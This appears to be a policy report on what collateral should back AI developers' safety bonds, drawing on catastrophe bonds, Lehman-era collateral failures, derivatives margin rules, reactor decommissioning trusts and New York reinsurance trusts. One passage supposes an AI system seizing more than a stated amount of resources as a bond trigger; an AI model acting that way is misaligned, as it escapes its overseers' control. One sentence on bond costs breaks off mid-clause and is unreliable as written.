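Insurers already use catastrophe bonds, which have to pay out after a disaster. The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds to investors and keeps their money as collateral. If a hurricane of a specified kind strikes, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise the investors get it back after three to five years, with generous interest.

Before 2008 an investment bank usually guaranteed a catastrophe bond's collateral through a total return swap. The bank received whatever the assets earned, paid a steady rate of interest in return and made up any fall in their value. Lehman Brothers did this for four bonds, which Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* lists as Willow Re ($250 million), Newton Re ($150 million), Ajax Re ($100 million) and Carillon ($84.5 million).

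When Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, nobody was left to make up the shortfall. A news story copied by the blog Beritabiz (2008) quotes an estimate that Ajax Re's assets might be worth as little as 18 cents on the dollar, and Willow Re's 80 to 90 cents. If the disaster Ajax Re covered had happened then, its insurer might have collected $18 million instead of $100 million. Lehman had promised to make good any losses on the assets, and a Goldman Sachs spokesman quoted in the same story said that Lehman had also made the investment decisions for Willow Re.

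The investors lost money without any hurricane. Willow Re missed an interest payment in February 2009, according to *Fixed Income Case Study, Swap Market*. Artemis' *Lehman linked catastrophe bond Newton Re Ltd. defaults on final payment* reports that Carillon could not repay its investors in full and that Newton Re missed its final payment in January 2011. The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, counted ten catastrophe bonds that had lost investors' principal, out of more than 300 issued over almost 20 years. Disasters caused six of the losses, and failed collateral caused the other four.

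Insurers stopped issuing catastrophe bonds for six months after Lehman's bankruptcy. Some of the first new ones still relied on a swap with another firm, according to Insurance Journal's *Cat Bond Market Still Seeking Collateral Solution* (2009). In May 2010 the reinsurer Munich Re instead backed an $80 million bond with a fund of US Treasury bills (Insurance Journal, 2010). NAIC later found that money market funds holding Treasuries had become the most common collateral and that no outstanding bond used the old swaps. The market has since grown to $56.2 billion (cited in GARP, 2025).

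A money market fund is safer collateral if it holds only Treasuries. The Reserve Primary Fund, which was not limited to Treasuries, had put just over 1% of its assets into Lehman's debt, and in September 2008 it could no longer pay its investors 100 cents on the dollar.

Some catastrophe bonds rely on a strong issuer instead of a separate pool of assets. The World Bank issues Jamaica's bonds, and the last one paid out in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026*. Caribbean storms don't affect the World Bank's ability to pay, and an AI disaster would probably have little effect on it either.

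### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for frontier developers. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets that are easy to sell. The developer would pay the investors each year, and pay more if independent assessors judged its safety practices poor. The article also suggests that regulators could require these bonds for a licence. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the tools for risks that ordinary insurers can't carry.

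AI Frontiers concedes that a payout would probably coincide with a sharp fall in AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time. Investors bear this wrong-way risk and will charge for it, but victims are not exposed to it because the money is already in the account.

The bonds would be expensive. An AI Frontiers article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The article suggests that the market could later reach $3 billion to $5 billion, but even $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of the losses from a $200 billion cyberattack. At the same rates, a $10 billion bond would cost a developer $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, roughly as much as the illustrative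 puts.

A bond like this would not normally pay out after a breach that caused no harm, so a regulator would need other collateral to punish such a breach. The trigger also affects how quickly victims get their money. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims could wait years for cash that is already in the account. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system taking control of more than a stated amount of resources, would release the money sooner but might do so after the wrong event.

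### When the safe assets are out of reach

Treasury bills are electronic records held at the Federal Reserve and at custodians, which are banks that hold securities for others. A cyberattack on a custodian could delay a payment even if the bills had lost no value. If the disaster were an attack on the banking system by a developer's models, the call on the collateral and the delay would have the same cause.

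Failures of this kind have so far been short. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering securities, and it had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the American arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank, stopped it from settling Treasury trades normally, and it temporarily owed another bank about $9 billion. ICBC cleared the outstanding trades within days. In the week to 20 November 2026, cyberattacks and technology failures occurred across the United States, according to Asianet Newsable, but Treasuries kept trading throughout.

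Theft is less likely but would be harder to reverse. In 2016 hackers sent false payment orders for almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and stole $81 million. Even cash at a central bank is therefore only as secure as the system used to send payment orders. A waiting period for large payments would make theft harder but would also delay payments to victims.

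A beneficiary could reduce these risks by splitting the bond between two custodians that don't share software, with enough at each to pay the first few weeks of claims. Gold bars in a vault would survive a cyberattack, but a buyer would have to pay for them through banks that the attack might have disabled. Neither would help much if an attack disabled most of the payment system, because victims would have no working bank accounts.

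### All the assets compared

In the table, "data" means that prices or payments in a comparable event support the entry, and "reasoning" means that nothing comparable has happened or nobody has measured it. The data come from other industries or from events smaller than an AI disaster.

| Asset | Breach without harm | Disaster | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own shares | Keep most of their value (reasoning) | Lose most of their value (data from PG&E) | Worth little or nothing (data from other bankruptcies) |
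| Shares in other AI companies | Sell near the market price (data from one event) | Fall by an unknown amount (reasoning) | Lose around half (data, but no developer went bankrupt) |
| AI chips | Sell at the market price, less ageing (reasoning) | Depend on government restrictions (reasoning) | Lose heavily in a forced sale (reasoning) |
| Chipmaker's guarantee | Pays (reasoning) | Probably pays if other developers keep buying chips (reasoning) | Doubtful (data from insurers in 2008) |
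| Broad share index | Keeps nearly all its value (data from one event) | Falls, perhaps by more than a third (reasoning) | Falls by 12% to 38% (data) |
| Gold | Moves for unrelated reasons (data) | Could rise or fall (reasoning) | Can fall when investors need cash (data) |
| Long-dated Treasuries | Depend on interest rates (data) | Could rise or fall (reasoning) | Usually gain, unless rates stay high (data) |
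| Put options on AI shares | Pay little or nothing (reasoning) | Pay a large sum if the seller is solvent (reasoning) | Pay a large sum if the seller is solvent (data on share prices) |
| Uninsured bank deposit | Keeps its full value (data) | Depends on the bank (reasoning) | At risk if the bank's customers are technology firms (data from one bank) |
| Treasury bills | Keep their full value (data) | Keep their full value, but payment may be late (reasoning) | Keep their full value (data) |
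| Cash at the central bank | Keeps its full value (data) | Keeps its full value, but payment may be late (reasoning) | Keeps its full value (data) |

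## What rules would keep unreliable collateral out?

Regulators in three other industries already restrict the assets a firm may set aside for someone else's benefit. Banks post collateral to each other on derivatives, reactor owners pay into trusts for dismantling their plants, and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, fund trusts for the companies they cover. All three sets of rules exclude securities issued by the firm's own corporate group, but they differ on whether to allow shares in other firms in its industry.

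### Collateral for derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on a market price, such as the airline's oil swap. Many pass through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, set minimum rules for the rest in *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2020). The two parties must exchange collateral, normally every day, to cover whatever one currently owes the other. They must also post extra collateral in case one defaults and prices move before the other can replace the contracts.

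The standard explicitly addresses wrong-way risk by stating that the collateral's price should have no "significant correlation with the creditworthiness of the counterparty", which rules out the counterparty's own securities. The two bodies considered admitting only cash and the best government debt, but chose a longer list partly so that firms would need less cash. That list includes good corporate bonds, gold and shares in major indices. Riskier assets get a haircut, which is 15% for index shares in the standard schedule. Banks should also avoid relying too much on one issuer, but the standard sets no numerical cap.

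This list would be too generous for a safety bond. It includes Nvidia's shares because the company is in the main American indices. A supervisor could still refuse them from OpenAI because the two firms' values are correlated. A 15% haircut would barely have covered the shares' 14% fall on 20 November, and they had already been falling for six weeks.

A rule against correlated collateral also depends on banks noticing the correlation. Archegos, an American investment firm, used derivatives to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. When the shares fell in March 2021, it could not post the extra collateral its banks demanded, and the banks had to sell the same shares at about the same time, losing as much as $10 billion. *Basel stops short on wrong-way risk*, an article on Risk.net, reports that experts doubt whether newer guidelines would prevent a repeat.

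### Trusts for dismantling reactors

The American rule for reactors is much stricter about securities from the rest of the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* bars a trust from buying securities of the reactor's owner "or any other owner or operator of any nuclear power reactor". The ban covers both specific and general wrong-way risk. The trust may hold broad index funds, but no more than 10% of its assets may be indirectly invested in companies that own reactors.

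The rule applies only to owners that can't recover their costs through regulated electricity prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2002) explained that the officials who set those prices had overseen the trusts, but deregulation was ending that oversight. The industry's main association said that the rule, with some improvements, should increase public confidence, and ten others endorsed its comments. One reactor owner asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2002).

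The Commission is less strict about guarantees, and lets a financially strong company guarantee the money itself, much as coal companies did. The federal rules, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, require the company's net worth to be at least ten times the sum it guarantees, not counting the reactor or its site. An equivalent test for AI would leave out a developer's models and data centres. A developer with $100 billion of other net assets could then guarantee up to $10 billion. But it could still spend those assets, and the coal regulators were reluctant to demand better collateral once the companies were struggling.

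Insurance and letters of credit must renew automatically unless the issuer gives at least 90 days' notice. If the owner fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the issuer must pay the full sum into the trust before the cover expires. This would stop an insurer from dropping its cover after an AI disaster without paying, though insurers would probably charge a lot for such a promise.

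Some of these details may change. The law firm Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) describes a July proposal that would revise decommissioning funding, and Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on ACRS reform* (2026) reports a September proposal to overhaul decommissioning rules.

### Trusts behind reinsurance

An insurer that passes risk to a reinsurer needs to know that the reinsurer will pay. New York's Regulation 114 sets terms for a trust that holds the reinsurer's assets for the insurer. *Additional conditions applicable to reinsurance agreements*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, limits the trust to cash, certificates of deposit and certain investments whose issuer is "not the parent, subsidiary or affiliate" of either company.

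The same trusts can back a captive insurer. IRMI's *Regulation 114 trust* describes an arrangement in which an ordinary insurer issues the policy, passes the risk to the captive and has to approve the assets in the captive's trust. If a developer set up a captive, the ban on the parent's securities would keep the developer's own shares out of the trust.

The New York State Senate's *Types of reserve investments permitted for non-life insurers* lists government debt, corporate debt rated A or higher, and listed shares in American companies whose debt qualifies among the permitted investments. The list does not exclude shares in other insurers. The trust counts its assets at market price, without a haircut. New York law limits an insurer's own investments, for instance to 1% of its assets in any one company's shares. But the trust rule refers only to the types of investment, so the limits may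 not apply to the trust.

The rating test could admit collateral that carries AI risk. Moody's rated CoreWeave's March loan A3, one notch below a plain A, so similar debt with a slightly better rating could qualify. Unrated debt can also qualify if it is not mainly speculative and is backed by collateral worth at least the amount owed. Chip-backed debt could arguably meet that test.

The table applies all three sets of rules to collateral from OpenAI, treating AI developers as the equivalent of reactor owners.

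| Asset pledged by OpenAI | Derivatives standard | Reactor-trust rule | New York list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own shares | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| Anthropic shares | Allowed after a haircut if in a major index, unless too correlated | Banned | Allowed only if Anthropic's debt qualifies |
| Nvidia shares | Allowed after a haircut, unless too correlated | Allowed, because the ban covers owners and not suppliers | Probably allowed at market price |
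| S&P 500 fund | Allowed after a haircut | Allowed within the 10% cap | Allowed only if at least 90% of it is in qualifying shares |
| AI chips | Too hard to sell | Too hard to sell | Not on the list |
| Treasury bills | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The reactor rule is the best model for protecting the public, but an AI version would also need to exclude shares in chipmakers and cloud companies. Otherwise a developer could back its bond with shares in its suppliers.

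### Lists, haircuts and caps

The simplest rule would be a closed list of eligible assets. The regulator would refuse anything not on the list, so a developer couldn't post a new kind of asset before anyone had studied it. The derivatives standard is more open, since its list only gives examples and national supervisors can add to it.

If the list includes anything riskier than bills, the regulator needs haircuts. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Margin requirements*, the extra collateral on a derivative has to cover losses over ten days in all but the worst 1% of cases, judged from data that include a crisis. That method can't produce a haircut for an AI disaster, because no past data include one. The regulator would have to choose a price fall for the event in which it needs the money. With d for that fall and s for the discount on a quick sale, as before,

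haircut = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − s)

The falls and discounts in the table are illustrative.

| Asset | Fall in a disaster | Discount for a quick sale | Haircut | Pledge needed for $10bn of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own shares | 80% | 20% | 84% | $62.5bn |
| Chipmaker's shares | 60% | 10% | 64% | $27.8bn |
| Broad share index | 38% | 1% | 39% | $16.3bn |
| Treasury bills | None | 0.1% | 0.1% | $10.0bn |

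The 84% haircut assumes that the developer survives the disaster. If the disaster bankrupts the developer, the right haircut is 100%, which amounts to banning the collateral.

A cap limits the damage if the regulator chooses the wrong haircut. Suppose that AI-linked companies make up 40% of an index fund, and the regulator caps indirect AI holdings at 10% of a $10 billion bond. The developer could then put at most $2.5 billion into the fund and would hold the other $7.5 billion in bills. If a disaster cut AI shares by 80% and other shares by 10%, the bond would still be worth $9.05 billion.

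Someone would have to decide which companies count as AI-linked. Nvidia does, but the definition could also include a power company that sells mainly to data centres, or a life insurer that owns a lot of AI debt. The regulator could look at which shares fell in autumn 2026, but those links may not last. Under the derivatives standard, banks' models are not allowed to offset risks in one asset class against risks in another, because relationships between asset classes "may be more likely to break down in a period of financial stress".

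### Valuation and control

Haircuts and caps do little good if the starting price is wrong. For a private company such as OpenAI, the latest price may come from a funding round several months earlier. Suppose investors valued a developer at $500 billion in June and the sector fell 40% by November. A pledge of 5% of its shares would be on the books at $25 billion but worth about $15 billion. An independent valuer chosen by the regulator could correct this if it revalued the shares often enough. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires a new valuation only every six months for some bank loans, but Nvidia's shares once lost almost half their value in six weeks.

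The developer should not control the collateral either. Reactor owners may not manage their trusts' investments, except through index funds. In October 2022 the Commission objected to a trust agreement for the Indian Point plant that appeared to let the plant's owner, Holtec, appoint itself investment manager, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022). Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Required conditions*, the trustee must be a bank independent of both companies.

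New York also makes the reinsurer sign over its assets in advance, so the insurer can take and sell them without asking, even if the reinsurer is insolvent. The contract can require the insurer to return any excess with interest. An AI regulator with the same rights could pay victims before arguing with the developer. The developer would need a quick way to challenge the decision, since wrongly losing $10 billion for a year could ruin it.

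### The trouble with top-ups

Suppose a regulator needs $5 billion of cover and accepts $10 billion of a developer's own shares at a 50% haircut. The table uses prices reported by CNA to show the top-up the regulator would have demanded on each date if the shares had moved as Anthropic's did.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Market value of pledge | Counted after 50% haircut | Top-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
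| 19 November | $115.10 | $10bn | $5bn | None |
| 25 November | $73.85 | $6.4bn | $3.2bn | $1.8bn |
| 3 December | $122.18 | $10.6bn | $5.3bn | None |

Eight days after the low, the developer would no longer have needed the top-up. If it had raised the $1.8 billion by selling new shares at $73.85, those shares would have been worth almost $3 billion on 3 December, so the sale would have cost existing shareholders about $1.2 billion. It could have posted more of its own shares instead, but because of the haircut it would have needed $3.6 billion of them, and they would have had the same weakness as the shares already posted.

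Nobody could have known on 25 November that the price would recover. If the shares had gone on to fall 80% from their high, the original pledge would have been worth $2 billion, and the cash top-up would have nearly doubled the beneficiary's collateral.

Anthropic could easily have paid $1.8 billion, but a weaker developer might not survive the demand. Suppose it has $4 billion in cash and spends $500 million a month more than it earns. After the top-up, its cash would last just over four months instead of eight. Investors who noticed might sell, which would lower the share price and lead to another top-up. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that the developer would also be under pressure to spend less on safety.

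The derivatives standard discourages "cliff-edge" triggers, which suddenly demand a large amount of extra collateral. AIG's contracts had such triggers, tied to its credit rating. The standard also calls for haircuts high enough in good times that they don't have to rise sharply in a crisis.

A regulator could go further and stop reapplying the full haircut after the price has fallen. At Anthropic's low, the shares in the example were still worth $6.4 billion, more than the $5 billion the regulator needed. If the regulator had required a top-up only when their market value dropped below $6 billion, the developer would not have owed one. But the bond would have been weaker, because a further fall of 60% would have left only $2.6 billion. Giving the developer three months to pay would also weaken the bond, and a sudden disaster leaves no time for a top-up.

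### The cost of cash and bills

Treasury bills need almost no top-ups, but they tie up money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and IOSCO accept that assets posted as extra collateral on derivatives "cannot be readily deployed for other uses".

If investors in a developer expect a return of 15% a year and Treasury bills pay 4.5%, the difference on a $10 billion bond is $1.05 billion a year, close to the estimated cost of a catastrophe bond of the same size. The bond probably costs the developer less than that. Investors want 15% because AI companies are risky, and holding $10 billion of bills makes a company slightly less risky, so they should accept a slightly lower return. The remaining costs are the fees for raising the money, tax on the interest and the chance of forfeiting the bond, which is meant to be a cost.

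A developer that couldn't raise the money for a $10 billion bond would have to cut its spending. Suppose it spends $20 billion a year, including $1 billion on safety. If it cut every budget equally for a year to fund the bond, safety would lose $500 million. Safety might lose more, since it is easy to cut. The regulator could forbid cuts to safety while the developer built up the bond, but the developer might relabel other research as safety work.

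A $10 billion bond would burden small developers much more than large ones, since it is 1% of the value of a $1 trillion developer but half the value of a $20 billion one. Bank regulators addressed a similar complaint by exempting the first €50 million of extra collateral between two trading partners. The exemption applies to a whole corporate group, so a bank can't claim it several times by trading through subsidiaries.

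An AI regulator could exempt small developers in the same way, but the reasoning behind the bank rule applies poorly to AI. Small traders pose little danger to the financial system, while a small developer might release a model that helps attackers as much as a large rival's would. The exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do. A small developer with a dangerous model would still face a bond it couldn't afford. Critics would say that this protects the largest companies from competition. Supporters would reply that a developer that can't afford the bond couldn't compensate victims either.

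### Phasing in, or a small safe core

A regulator could give developers time to raise the money. Bank regulators phased in the extra collateral on derivatives, starting in September 2016 with groups that had more than €3 trillion of contracts. The last stage, in September 2022, lowered the threshold to €8 billion. They postponed parts of the timetable three times, most recently because of Covid-19. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) found no material issues, though the two bodies were reviewing their own rules.

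If a developer funded a $10 billion bond at $2 billion a year, a disaster just after the second payment would leave only $4 billion for victims. The developer could post its own shares to cover the unfunded part and replace them with Treasury bills as it raised cash. Both the derivatives standard and the New York rule let firms swap one eligible asset for another of equal value. An AI regulator could allow only swaps into safer assets.

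The regulator could also make the mixture permanent, with a small core of bills plus discounted assets. The next table ignores the cost of selling and uses the illustrative price falls of 10%, 60% and 80% from the earlier example. In that example, the beneficiary needed $1 billion after a breach without harm, $3 billion in a collapse and $10 billion in a disaster.

| Bond | Breach without harm | Collapse | Disaster | If the shares become worthless |
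|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn of bills | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| $3bn of bills, $7bn of own shares | $9.3bn | $5.8bn | $4.4bn | $3bn |
| $3bn of bills, $35bn of own shares | $34.5bn | $17bn | $10bn | $3bn |
| $10bn of own shares | $9bn | $4bn | $2bn | Nothing |

A $3 billion core would be enough for a breach or a collapse, even if the shares became worthless. In a disaster, it would pay the first victims, but payment to the others would depend on the developer's survival. Together with the core, the $35 billion of shares covers the full $10 billion only if the share price falls by no more than 80%.

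An index fund would be a more reliable top layer, because $11.3 billion of it would still be worth $7 billion after a 38% fall, whatever happened to the developer. But the developer would have to buy the fund, and $7 billion of bills would cost less.
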